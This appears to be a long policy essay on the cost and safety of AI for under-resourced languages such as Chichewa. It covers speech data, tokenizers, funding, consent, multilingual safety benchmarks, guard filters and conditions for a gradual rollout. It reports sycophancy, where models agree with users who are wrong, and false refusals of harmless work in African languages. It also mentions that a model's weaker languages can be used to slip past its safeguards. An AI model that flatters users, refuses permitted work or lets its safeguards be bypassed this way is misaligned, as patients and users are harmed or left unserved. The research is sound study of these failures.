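Training is probably the cheapest part. By a common rule of thumb, it takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training 4 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would finish in 83 hours, and renting it at $3 an hour would cost about $250. Having a large model rewrite those 5 billion tokens beforehand would cost $5,000 at $1 per million tokens and $50,000 at $10. Failed attempts and engineers' salaries would add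 to the cost of both training and rewriting.

Much of the text this method adds is translated English, so it can improve a model's grammar while leaving its norms Anglocentric. The adaptation also applies to only one base model. When a much better one comes out, somebody has to repeat the work, or Chichewa speakers are left with an old model adapted to their language.

General models may overtake a model built for one language. Anthropic's small models improved greatly in Yoruba, and no Yoruba institution had to pay for that. A ministry with a limited budget should therefore probably buy speech data and tests before it buys a model, because they will still be useful with the next model.

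### An off-ramp, or only a detour?

Cross-lingual transfer might make much of this spending unnecessary. Rehm, Grützner-Zahn and Barth (2025), in *Are Multilingual Language Models an Off-ramp for Under-resourced Languages?*, suggest that it could be an alternative for languages that will never have enough text for a model of their own. They point out that Llama and Gemma 2 scored surprisingly well in languages such as Slovenian and Latvian, despite little training data in those languages.

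That is encouraging for Europe but weaker evidence for Malawi. Slovenian and Latvian have few speakers, but they have newspapers, universities and official EU translations. Portuguese, another of Rehm and colleagues' examples, has plenty of text. The researchers list several unanswered questions, including how much data a language needs, how many languages one model should hold and which languages help each other most. They also warn that many tests are biased towards American culture, so a high score may reflect transferred American facts more than skill in the language.

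For languages with almost no text, the remaining option is translation. For example, a system can translate an Inuktitut question into English, have an English-centred model answer it, and translate the answer back. Zamir and colleagues built a translator for this that scored about 4 points higher than a commercial one on a 100-point scale. Going through English raised accuracy by about 14% over asking the model directly in Inuktitut.

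But each step can add errors. If each translation preserves the medical meaning 95% of the time and the model is right 95% of the time, the patient gets a correct answer only about 86% of the time. This approach also requires translated text for training. Nunavut's legislature publishes its debates in Inuktitut and English, but few other languages with so little text on the web have a comparable resource.

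Misra, Zamir and colleagues argued that no technical workaround exists for the language barrier. The Inuktitut result suggests that this is too strong, because going through English is a workaround, and it helped. But every one of these routes still depends on some text, recordings or tests produced by speakers of the language. Technology can therefore reduce the human work a language needs, perhaps by a great deal, but cannot eliminate it.

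### The higher price of each answer

Once a service is running, the same content may cost more in some languages than in English, because tokenizers split it into more tokens.

In 2023, Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. The gap is much smaller with newer tokenizers. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it published token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages. The greeting took 145 tokens in Gujarati and 27 in English with the old tokenizer, and 33 and 24 with the new one, which OpenAI kept for GPT-5. Gujarati therefore went from needing about 440% more tokens than English to needing 38% more. One greeting is a tiny sample, but it clearly shows the gap narrowing.

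If a Malawian health service gave a million answers a year, each 400 tokens long in English, it would pay $4,000 for them in English at $10 per million tokens. The same answers would cost $5,500 at Gujarati's token multiple, and $8,000 if Chichewa needed twice as many tokens as English. An extra $4,000 a year is unfair to Chichewa speakers, but it is small next to the cost of speech data.

The need for a better model could raise costs more than the tokenizer does. Small, cheap models do nearly as well as large ones in Spanish but considerably worse in Yoruba. If a small model at $2 per million tokens is good enough in English, while Chichewa needs the large one at $10, the English service costs $800 a year and the Chichewa one $8,000. The Chichewa service uses twice as many tokens, and each token costs five times as much because the service needs the larger model. A fairer tokenizer would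 fix only the difference in token count.

### Why companies pay too little

A large AI company could easily afford any of these sums. Yet a company that paid $122,000 for an open dataset of Chichewa speech would get perhaps a few paying customers in Malawi, and its competitors would get the same data for free. Keeping the data private would stop competitors from using it, but then every other organisation would have to collect its own.

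Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit that advises pregnant women and new mothers, adapted its service using more than a million real questions and answers that it does not share, according to the Center for Global Development. The center calls this kind of work costly and arduous. Jacaranda has good reasons to protect mothers' questions, but without that data the next maternity service will have to start from the beginning.

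Foundations, aid agencies and technology companies' charitable programmes fill part of the funding gap. The Gates Foundation, with British and German aid, put $3.4 million into Swahili voice data, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Common Voice Receives $3.4 Million Investment*. India is an important exception, as its government's Bhashini programme reportedly spent $6–7 million on data for 22 languages, or about $300,000 each. International Policy Digest compares that spending with the World Bank's commitment of about $350 million to a digital identity system in Ethiopia.

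LINGUA Africa offers up to $50,000 in cash for data, $100,000 for a model or tool and $250,000 for an application, plus computing credits (Vota, 2026, *Apply Now*). Recipients must release open resources. The total is over $1 million, according to *Microsoft, Partners Launch $1 Million+ ‘LINGUA Africa Open Call’ Initiative* (Aimuengheuwa, 2026). The 26 winning projects cover more than 50 languages, so $1 million would come to less than $20,000 per language, enough for about 80 hours of speech at African Next Voices' rate.

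Several of the projects support Chichewa. Besides the two health projects, Microsoft lists winners that will use it for legal help for women and girls, advice to farmers and, under the name Nyanja, a collection of community journalism. Most of Africa's more than 2,000 languages received no support.

These funders overlap a great deal. The Gates Foundation has supported African Next Voices, RESPIN, the Swahili project, LINGUA Africa and the World Bank's work in Malawi. Far less of this data would exist without the foundation, but a change in its priorities could affect dozens of languages at once. Grants also tend to pay for creating resources rather than maintaining them. If a $122,000 collection lost 10% of its value each year, as in the worked example, someone would need to provide about $12,000 a year, a fairly small sum, to keep it current.

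### What Europe asked for, and what 60 organisations promised

Rich governments also underfund language technology. The European Union gives its 24 official languages equal legal status, and in 2018 the European Parliament called for a large, long-term funding programme for language technology. Rehm and colleagues report that no concrete action of that kind followed. From 2021 to 2023, an EU project called European Language Equality measured the gap between languages and drew up a programme to close it by 2030. It found that every European language except English and, to some extent, French, Spanish and German was significantly under-resourced. Rehm and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, now think the EU is unlikely to fund the programme.

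The EU has paid for a smaller project, a marketplace where organisations can share or sell language data. More than 100 organisations have joined its user group, but Rehm and colleagues expect it to take some years to become really useful. Speakers of a small language in Mozambique should not count on their government for a dedicated programme when the EU, which is legally committed to Maltese, has not provided one for that language.

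In September 2026, 60 organisations signed a pledge to help an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in AI use it "in their own language and voice" within five years. Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the OpenAI Foundation, Masakhane and the World Bank among the signatories. They agreed to work on open data, tests that track progress, usable tools and reaching people safely.

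The joint commitment published by the Gates Foundation does not specify an amount of money, which languages it will cover or a minimum standard of quality. The signatories still have to work out the coalition's structure and governance over the coming year. Meta and the government of Malawi are not among the signatories. The foundation separately committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and farming, as the Associated Press reports, but that money is not set aside for language data.

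The missing standard worries me less than it might if the money were obviously out of reach, but it isn't.

At $122,000 per language, 500 hours of speech in each of 500 languages would cost $61 million, about 6% of that $1 billion, which the signatories could easily afford. But without an agreed standard, they could also declare success once chatbots produce text in enough languages, which many chatbots already do.

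### Consent, pay and ownership

A low price per hour can mean that speakers did some of the work unpaid. Wanzare and colleagues paid speakers only for recordings that reviewers accepted, and reviewers rejected 6–17% of the spontaneous ones, mostly for poor sound or background noise. Speakers with bad phones or noisy homes therefore did some work for nothing. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* describes a Bambara project in which only about 70% of the recorded time survived automatic cleaning. Paying speakers for every hour they record would be fairer, and the extra cost is small. If a project in Malawi did this at the Kenyan rate and 70% of the recorded time was usable, speakers' pay for 500 usable hours would rise from $7,700 to about $11,000.

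Getting consent also takes staff time. Many Kenyan speakers were uneasy about giving their ID and phone numbers, and some doubted the project's intentions. The team relied on respected local people to explain the project. It then released the recordings under an irrevocable licence that allows commercial use, so a speaker who later regrets taking part cannot take back copies that companies have already downloaded.

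In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to read Māori sentences aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 of them recorded some 310 hours. At NaijaVoices' cost per hour, those recordings would have come to more than $100,000. People responded so quickly because they wanted their language to survive and knew the station, which had spent decades earning their trust.

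Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. Its licence permits uses that benefit Māori, and it has declined to hand the data to large technology companies. It still gained speech recognition while keeping control, because it used the recordings to build its own recogniser.

Te Hiku's control over the recordings means that researchers elsewhere cannot freely reuse them, and most small languages have no broadcaster with its own engineers to do the same. Te Hiku also cannot stop companies from using other sources. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech recogniser on over 1,300 hours of internet audio labelled as Māori, and Zamir and colleagues built their Māori model from web text and translated English. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the Mozilla Data Collective, told the Associated Press that training on scraped language data was AI's "original sin".

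Shikwambane's *A Global First* describes an African project, the Esethu Framework, under which companies pay to use a dataset and the income goes into expanding it. The Malawi Voice Data Commons gives communities a say over recordings in Chichewa, Chitumbuka and Chiyao, according to Portulans Institute. Either approach could help with upkeep and fairness, though a fee may put off companies that already see little profit in Chichewa.

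### Waiting for permission

A developer can shorten the wait for a Chichewa medical test by spending $5,800. But when a developer needs a community's permission, it has to accept that the answer may be no, and offering more money might even make a poor community's agreement less free. If the community's members decide against an AI system after a fair discussion, the resulting gap in AI use is their choice. It would be wrong to count that gap as harm from delay in the same way as one that exists because nobody paid for a test.

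It is often unclear who can give permission to use recordings. A Māori broadcaster with close ties to its community can reasonably claim to look after its listeners' recordings, but no single body represents the over 20 million Chichewa speakers in several countries. A Malawian radio station can license its archive to the World Bank, but a farmer who phoned in ten years ago to complain about fertiliser prices probably never imagined that the call would be used to train an AI model. The project could leave out callers, or ask stations to announce the plan on air and remove the recordings of anyone who objects.

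Permission to use recordings is separate from permission to offer a service. Speakers might want a health assistant but refuse to give their voices to a foreign company. The developer could then look for a local guardian for the data. Or speakers might be happy to record stories for their grandchildren but not want a chatbot. While the community decides, a ministry can train transcribers and pay clinicians to write medical questions, so that if the community agrees, a shortage of tools does not add years to the wait.

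## What safety tooling is missing in other languages

Testing a Chichewa assistant on medical questions can show whether its advice is correct, but not whether it would help a man track his wife's phone or turn away a girl with an ordinary question about contraception. These behaviors depend on safeguards, which developers have built and tested mostly in English. If a system is released in a language before its safeguards work in it, users may get harmful answers that English speakers would not, as well as refusals of harmless questions. People who want harmful material can also use a model's weaker languages to get around its safeguards, so the problem affects English speakers too.

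A basic safety test for one language would probably take a small team a few months and cost around $11,000, and a simple filter would add little to either. Making the safeguards as good as they are in English would take much longer, and for most languages nobody knows how long.

### Harmful requests in ten African languages

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Zulu and Wolof. The AI model Grok 3 generated roughly 500 local scenarios per language, such as fraudsters posing as a refugee charity in the Congolese city of Goma, and wrote two harmful and two harmless requests for each. In the Goma scenario, one harmful request is for a scam email and one harmless request is about how to register a charity, so a model can't do well by blocking every mention of refugees. Native speakers labelled the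 prompts and corrected Google's translations of them.

The researchers then compared models' answers to the same prompts in the African languages and in English. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers. A model earns a higher safety score both by declining harmful requests and by helping with harmless ones.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
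|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna was almost as safe in the African languages as in English, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 44 points lower in them. Small open models like Llama 3.1 8B are the ones a clinic with a poor internet connection could run on its own computer, so people with the worst access may also get the weakest safeguards.

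Many answers were harmless only because they were useless. The researchers call this "incidental non-assistance", as when a model answers a request for a scam email with something incoherent or irrelevant. Counting only how often a model failed to help would make this look like a working safeguard, but the protection would disappear as the model's Hausa improved.

GPT-5.6 Luna's score may be biased, because its grader came from the same company and AI graders may rate similar models too favourably. Human reviewers agreed with 87–96% of the grader's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. They did not check its labels in Wolof or Twi, which have much less text online.

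### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

A model can also do harm when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A mother might tell it that her baby's fever has gone, so she thinks she can stop the malaria tablets early. It would be dangerous for the model to simply agree. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong sycophancy.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured sycophancy in 38 languages and six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. They used 4,950 prompts per language on 33 topics. For each prompt, they prepared two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that refused or disagreed. They then calculated which reply the model was more likely to produce, so they didn't have to grade garbled text.

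The models favoured the agreeing reply 20.5–37.3% of the time in 19 languages with plentiful data, and 35.2–57.2% of the time in five languages that are almost absent from instruction data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The increase was about as large for dangerous topics, such as illegal activities and drug use, as for technology or entertainment.

Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages, had a rate of only 19.5% in the study's middle group of languages, which includes Hindi and Tamil, but 56.8% in the five worst-served languages. Developers can evidently remove the gap in languages they work on, but other languages don't automatically benefit.

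The highest rates are hard to interpret. A model that understood nothing would choose the agreeing reply about half the time, so a rate of 57% may reflect incomprehension more than a tendency to agree. Several models passed 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which is higher than guessing would produce, though the wording of the agreeing replies might also have been easier to predict. Whatever the cause, a user could not rely on these models for correction. The study did not include the leading commercial models, which may do much better.

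### Filters that cannot follow the conversation

A guard model could catch some bad answers before the user sees them. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose models on this task. The test started from questions that 155 professionals in six African countries, including Malawi, wrote to expose weaknesses in AI. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for a good answer. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate translated both into ten African languages. The tested models had to identify which conversations broke the rules.

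The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A model that caught 80 of 100 violations and raised 20 false alarms would score 80.

| Model | Everything in English | African conversation, English rules | Everything in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
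| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Even the best model's score fell by 18 points when everything, including the rules, was in an African language. Keeping the rules in English recovered part of the loss, so a health ministry using one of these models should probably write its rules in English even if its patients write in Chichewa. Llama Guard's low English score partly reflects a poor fit with the test, because it has a fixed list of harms and can't apply rules written for a particular case.

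General-purpose models often detect harmful prompts better than specialized guard models do. In AfriGuard, too, nearly half the guard models scored 53.1 or lower at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, when guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while most of the others blocked too many harmless ones.

Among the ten UbuntuGuard languages, models made the most errors in Nyanja, at 44%. That is worrying for the clinic, but the sample is very small. UbuntuGuard kept only 39 of its 144 Nyanja conversations because the other translations scored too low on an automatic check. If one model got 44% of 39 conversations wrong, its true error rate could be about 30% to 60%.

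They dropped Tumbuka, another language of Malawi, altogether. Its translated conversations averaged 0.38 out of 100 on the check, which relies on an AI model. Either Google's Tumbuka translations were terrible or the check didn't work in Tumbuka, and the project had no Tumbuka speaker who could tell which.

### False refusals

Few studies measure how often models refuse harmless requests in poorly documented languages. Azime and colleagues found some evidence while choosing an AI grader. Claude Fable 5 blocked or failed to complete 10.8% of its judgments on harmless prompts in African languages, compared with 3.4% in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 823 of their judgments in both the African languages and English.

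The researchers stopped Claude's run early to save money, and grading an answer about fraud is different from answering a patient, so the result doesn't mean Claude would refuse one in ten of the clinic's questions. But a threefold difference between languages is still a fault, and the other two models' results show it is avoidable. Refusals of Zulu medical questions were rare in *HealMed*, so a bad answer is probably a bigger risk for the clinic than no answer.

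In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) want developers to publish two rates for each language: the attack success rate, which is how often a model produces forbidden content when someone tries to get it, and the false refusal rate, which is how often it declines a request that the community considers legitimate. Publishing both is sensible because a model could bring the first rate to zero by refusing every request, or the second by refusing none. AfriGuard suggests that developers should also report whether the answers make sense, since a model that answered every request with incoherent text would score very well on both rates.

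Lucas and colleagues overstate how much is known about false refusals. They rely on *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which found that GPT-4's answers were less often relevant in poorly documented languages. But that study used only malicious prompts, so it can't show how often GPT-4 refused harmless ones.

### Why safety training carries over badly

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests partly by giving it examples and partly with a reward model, which scores its answers. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer A is

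*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

With scores of 2 and 0, for example, the estimate is 88%. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

All of this depends on the scores being right. Suppose the main model writes 100 pairs of answers in Hausa, each with one safe and one harmful answer. If the reward model scores the safe answer higher in 65 pairs, training pushes the main model toward safe answers 65 times and toward harmful ones 35 times, a net gain of 30. If it scores the safe answer higher in only 50 pairs, these effects cancel out and the main model learns nothing about safety. More computing power would not help, because the scores would still be no better than chance.

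Lucas and colleagues argue that this is roughly what happens. They report that reward models pick the better answer 63–66% of the time in well-documented languages but only 49–50% of the time in poorly documented ones. They conclude that developers have to build safety in during pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from raw text, because later safety training comes too late. They acknowledge that their key figures come mainly from Shen and colleagues and that others need to replicate them.

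Those figures come from old models. Shen and colleagues tested Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, before and after Meta's safety training. Before the training, 77.4% of the relevant answers to harmful requests were harmful in well-documented languages, compared with 80.4% in five poorly documented ones, including Hausa and Igbo. After the training, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%, so the gap grew from 3 to about 21 percentage points.

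Even so, harmful answers in the poorly documented languages fell by 23 points, about half the improvement elsewhere. That drop is too large to call later training "structurally ineffective", as Lucas and colleagues do. Their explanation better fits another result from Shen and colleagues, who trained a reward model on machine-translated comparisons and used it on Llama 2 themselves. The rate of harmful answers in the poorly documented languages then fell only from 80.4% to 78.0%.

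The percentages also leave out irrelevant answers. After Meta's training, about 91% of Llama 2's answers were relevant in the well-documented languages, compared with only 37% in the others. Out of 100 harmful requests, it therefore gave about 32 harmful answers in the well-documented languages and 21 in the poorly documented ones, such as Hausa, where it often wasn't competent enough to give a harmful answer.

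GPT-4 was much more competent. By the same calculation, it gave about 1 harmful answer per 100 requests in well-documented languages and about 22 in poorly documented ones. A model can therefore become relatively more dangerous in a language as it gets better at using that language, until its safeguards there improve too. This is a reason not to treat a rising score on a general-knowledge test as evidence of safety.

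### What would refute the explanation

Lucas and colleagues name three findings that would prove them wrong, which is more than most position papers do.

They would abandon the explanation if a reward model trained only in well-documented languages were just as accurate in poorly documented ones. They propose to check this with *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024). The ten best reward models on it averaged 68–84% across 23 languages, far above chance. But those languages include relatively well-documented ones like Indonesian and Hebrew, and not Hausa, Igbo or Urdu. Somebody would have to add more poorly documented languages before the test could settle the question.

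Reward models transfer well between better-documented languages. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that English reward models were 3–4% more accurate on average than ones trained in the target language. In *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), a reward model from another language sometimes produced a better chatbot than one trained for the chatbot's own language. Developers may therefore not need to collect human comparisons in every language, at least for languages the underlying model already handles.

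Lucas and colleagues would also concede if later reward training worked as well as building safety in early. Their example of early success is Aya 101, the Cohere model that learned to refuse by imitating a safer model. But Aya 101 learned this during fine-tuning, and its developers describe it as an "instruction finetuned" model in their paper's title. So the best evidence Lucas and colleagues have for early intervention looks like evidence that later training can work.

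AfriGuard supports the same conclusion. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned small models on example requests with good answers, a method that needs no reward model. The average safety score in the African languages rose from 50.5 to 73.9 for AfriqueQwen3.5 4B and from 50.3 to 68.7 for Tiny Aya Earth. Pre-training still mattered, since AfriqueQwen's developers had already trained it on extra African-language text. The method is also fragile, as AfriqueQwen's score fell to 38.5 when the researchers added explicit safety labels to the examples.

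A better tokenizer might still close the gap by itself. Shah and colleagues found that some models agreed with users more often in languages whose words break into many tokens, and they treat this fragmentation as a cause. But such languages also tend to have less training text, so the data show only a correlation. An experiment that changed only the tokenizer would separate the effect of fragmentation from the effect of having less training text.

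The evidence so far suggests that a university in Malawi could make an existing model considerably safer in Chichewa by fine-tuning it, as long as the model already handled Chichewa reasonably well. If safety had to be added during pre-training, only the few companies that train large models could do this work.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), describes research in which teaching a model a new language weakened its safeguards even though the training text was harmless. Anyone who adapts a model to Chichewa should retest its safety afterwards.

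### Cheap filters and what they miss

Cross-lingual transfer can make a filter much cheaper to build. Bansal and Mishra (2025), who work for the AI security company Repello AI, trained a small guard model called CREST in 13 languages to cover 100. They started with an older model trained on text in all 100 languages and sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly the model represented the same sentences. They then trained it to separate safe from unsafe text in one or two well-documented languages from each group.

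The larger version of CREST averaged 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 poorly documented languages that were not in its safety training. Training in a related language worked about as well as training in the language itself. A version trained only in Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained in Assamese.

These averages make the filter look better than it is. Some of the tests, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. JailbreakBench is more informative because it has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and blocking everything would score 67. CREST scored 78 in English, 71 in Hausa and 69 in Thai, so in Hausa and Thai it was barely better than blocking everything.

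All the tests in those 11 languages were also machine-translated from English. On a separate set of culturally specific examples, the larger CREST model scored 56.8. Chichewa is not among the 100 languages CREST covers.

Azime and colleagues trained an even smaller filter, with 270 million parameters, on their African data. It performed about as well as Google's ShieldGemma, which has 9 billion parameters, and would run on an ordinary laptop. But ShieldGemma scored only 53.1 in these languages, so neither filter performs well. Grok also wrote both the training and test prompts using the same process, so the filter may do worse on real users' requests.

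Another inexpensive method is to translate a message into English and use an English filter. Lemofouet and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues, this beat multilingual filters for most poorly documented languages. A ministry could start using it immediately. But the filter can only check the translated text. If a slur is translated as an ordinary word for a neighbouring people, the filter has no basis for flagging it. The translation that turned a Malawian woman's broken water into "thrown away water" would likewise hide an emergency.

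A filter also needs local knowledge. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which the open model GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A filter can't catch such an answer unless its developers have taught it what the products are. In Singapore, developers trained a filter called LionGuard 2 on local categories of harm and on Singlish, a local form of English mixed with other languages. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 tests, and the developers found that adding crudely translated training data made it worse.

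A more basic problem for the clinic is that many of these filters look for bad requests. When a mother asks how much paracetamol to give her baby, her question is harmless, but the answer could give the wrong dose. A filter that reads only her question would miss the error. Checking the answer against written rules, as in UbuntuGuard, is closer to what the clinic needs. A nurse could supply a rule that every newborn with a fever should be sent to a clinic immediately, for example. Even then, the filter would catch only the mistakes covered by a rule.

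### Too few tests and too few people to grade them

Safety research has concentrated on English. Of the 207 safety studies that Lucas and colleagues reviewed, 18 meaningfully evaluated poorly documented languages. They searched only for publications in English, so they may have missed some local work. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, a 2025 review by Yong and colleagues of nearly 300 publications found that the gap between languages in safety research was growing. Lemofouet and colleagues list only three safety or truthfulness tests made for African languages. AfriGuard has since added another.

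AI graders can't simply fill the gap. Claude Fable 5, which also had trouble with harmless prompts, blocked or failed 71% of its judgments on harmful prompts in African languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on 36% of them, compared with 5% in English. A safeguard that stops a model from discussing dangerous material also stops it from checking whether another model handled it well.

Human raters have to read the language well, recognise local insults and euphemisms, and cope with hours of unpleasant material. UbuntuGuard had one volunteer checking translations in each of four languages, and none in the other six, including Nyanja. AfriGuard had three paid annotators and a coordinator for each language, most with training in linguistics, translation or education. It also gave them safety training, optional breaks and access to support.

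AfriGuard's staffing is a reasonable basis for estimating the work needed for one new language. AfriGuard doesn't report hours or pay rates, so the times below are guesses.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Local experts describe harms and write questions | 25 people, 8 hours each | 200 |
| Annotators check scenarios | 500 scenarios, 3 people, 3 minutes each | 75 |
| Annotators label prompts | 2,000 prompts, 3 people, 1.5 minutes each | 150 |
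| One annotator corrects translated prompts | 2,000 prompts, 2 minutes each | 67 |
| One annotator corrects translated model answers | 2,000 answers, 6 minutes each | 200 |
| Annotators grade one assistant | 500 answers, 3 people, 5 minutes each | 125 |
| Coordinator | 2 months | 320 |
| Total | | 1,137 |

At $10 an hour, this comes to about $11,400. The three annotators would each work for about five weeks, though recruitment, training and ethical approval could easily extend the project to six months. Training a small filter on the results would add little to the cost. Even at four times the estimate, the work would cost less than half as much as 500 hours of recorded speech.

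Malawi could build on UbuntuGuard. Malawian professionals helped write the questions behind it, and it includes 1,171 training examples in Nyanja (Chichewa). The researchers ran their automatic translation check only on the test examples, so a Chichewa speaker would need to review the training examples before they are used.

### How long "wait for the tooling" would be

One modest grant could pay for a Chichewa safety test, a trained group of raters and a filter with a measured error rate, and the work would not take long. If a government had waited three years for them and nobody had hired the annotators, technical difficulty would not explain the delay.

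Waiting for Chichewa safeguards to become as good as English ones could take indefinitely. The best model in UbuntuGuard scored 80.6 in African languages and 98.4 in English, and nobody has shown how to close that gap with a small budget. English safeguards are also improving, so those in another language could get much better every year and still not catch up. A fixed standard, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers, protects patients better than a promise of equality with English. Setting that standard is part of designing a rollout.

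Some of the work never ends, so a clinic that waited for it to be finished would wait forever. Every time the clinic changed its assistant's underlying model, the annotators would have to grade another 500 answers, which would cost about $1,250. Replacing a fifth of the test each year to keep up with new slang, drugs and scams would cost roughly $1,400 more. These are small sums, but somebody has to budget for them every year.

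The wait for safeguards would be longest in languages that models barely understand. A team that found annotators could write a safety test in Kuanyama as quickly as in Chichewa. But fine-tuning and filters would probably achieve little until models could hold a sensible conversation in the language. Those safeguards therefore depend on improving models' basic ability in the language, which a safety grant cannot do.

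## How gradual rollout differs from deployment without safeguards

A rollout is gradual when each step depends on a test that the service can fail. An early launch can start with the same small group of users and even use the same test, but no result would stop it. A clinic that has paid for a Chichewa safety test still has to decide what to do if the assistant fails, because the test protects nobody if the clinic would open the assistant to patients anyway.

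### Seven conditions

Suppose the clinic wants to start in three months. Its launch would count as gradual if it met seven conditions:

1. Only some people can use the assistant, or only for some tasks. The clinic might begin with 20 nurses, or with questions about vaccination dates.
2. The clinic sets a pass mark before it sees any results.
3. People who read Chichewa check a sample of real conversations every week.
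4. Patients can reach a person who speaks Chichewa.
5. A notice in Chichewa explains what the assistant cannot safely do.
6. Someone at the clinic can switch the assistant off the same day.
7. The next step has a date and a budget.

The pass mark has to be set first because people become more lenient as a launch approaches. A 2% rate of dangerous answers that would have alarmed them in January can look acceptable in March, once the health minister has agreed to attend the launch.

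The test also has to be large enough. When graders find no dangerous answers in a sample, a rough upper limit for the true rate is 3 divided by the number of answers they read. The true rate could still be as high as 6% if they find none in 50 answers, but it is probably below 0.6% if they find none in 500. Grading 500 answers would cost about $1,250 at the pay assumed for the Chichewa safety test, so the clinic could afford that.

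Weekly checks are for noticing when something changes. Suppose patients ask 1,000 questions a week and a reader spends five minutes on each of 100 answers. That takes about eight hours a week, or $4,300 a year at $10 an hour. If 4 answers in 1,000 are dangerous, the reader will find one about every two and a half weeks. If a model update raises that to 30, the reader will find about three a week, and the clinic will know something is wrong. But the reader never sees 90% of the answers, so most patients who get a dangerous one will be safe only if they can also ask a person.

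General warnings do little to help patients. Google warns users of AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine, that responses may include mistakes, and asks them to rate answers with a thumbs up or down. A Wolof speaker can't tell from this warning whether mistakes are more common in Wolof than in English, and a thumbs down helps only if the user can tell that the answer is wrong. A specific warning, such as "This assistant cannot give doses for babies, so please call the clinic", would be much more useful.

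Song, Cho and colleagues (2026), of South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the United Nations Development Programme, propose a different set of phases in *Building Safer AI for All Languages*. A model first learns to recognise a language's script and understand basic text, then to follow instructions, reason in context and handle uncertainty. Full safety training and monitoring come last. This order makes sense for building a model, since nobody can test safety in a language the model cannot read, but it would be a bad order for a clinic, which needs monitoring from the first day it has patients.

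### How a rollout turns into something else

A gradual rollout becomes deployment without safeguards when its tests can't detect problems or their results can't stop the launch. For example, a clinic serving Chichewa speakers might test its tool only in English, or use an AI grader that is unreliable in Chichewa. It might also run a good test but send the results to a software team that has no power to stop the launch.

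The ability to withdraw a system can also disappear gradually. Suppose the clinic reassigns the nurse who used to answer patients' calls, because the assistant now handles most of them. Switching the assistant off would then leave nobody to answer those calls, so the clinic will probably keep it running even if it works badly.

A gradual rollout becomes an indefinite wait when it has no date or no funding. A promise to open "when it is ready" does not commit anyone to making it ready, and in the worked example of a language's resource stock, the lasting damage came from an underfunded wait. Setting a safety standard that cannot be met, such as being as safe in Chichewa as in English, also makes the wait indefinite.

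If the ministry promises patients the assistant on 1 June whatever the results, it has planned a deployment without safeguards. The date should be for a decision. On 1 June the clinic would review the results and either open the assistant to patients or publish its reasons for not doing so, pay for repairs and set a date for the next test. A pilot with 20 nurses that runs for six years without such a decision is also a form of waiting.

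### Who wants to wait

*Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), published by the American digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, made an early case for caution when GPT-4 was new. Nicholas and Bhatia asked companies to disclose which languages they use language models in, give the models narrow tasks, and let people appeal to human reviewers who know the language. They thought governments should never rely solely on such models for decisions about things like immigration status or social services. But they thought governments could use chatbots to give health information if they tested them extensively in every language and kept human staff as well.

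Models have improved a lot since then, so much of what Nicholas and Bhatia wrote about model abilities is out of date. The conditions they set are less dated, because a patient who gets a wrong answer needs someone to complain to, even if wrong answers are rare.

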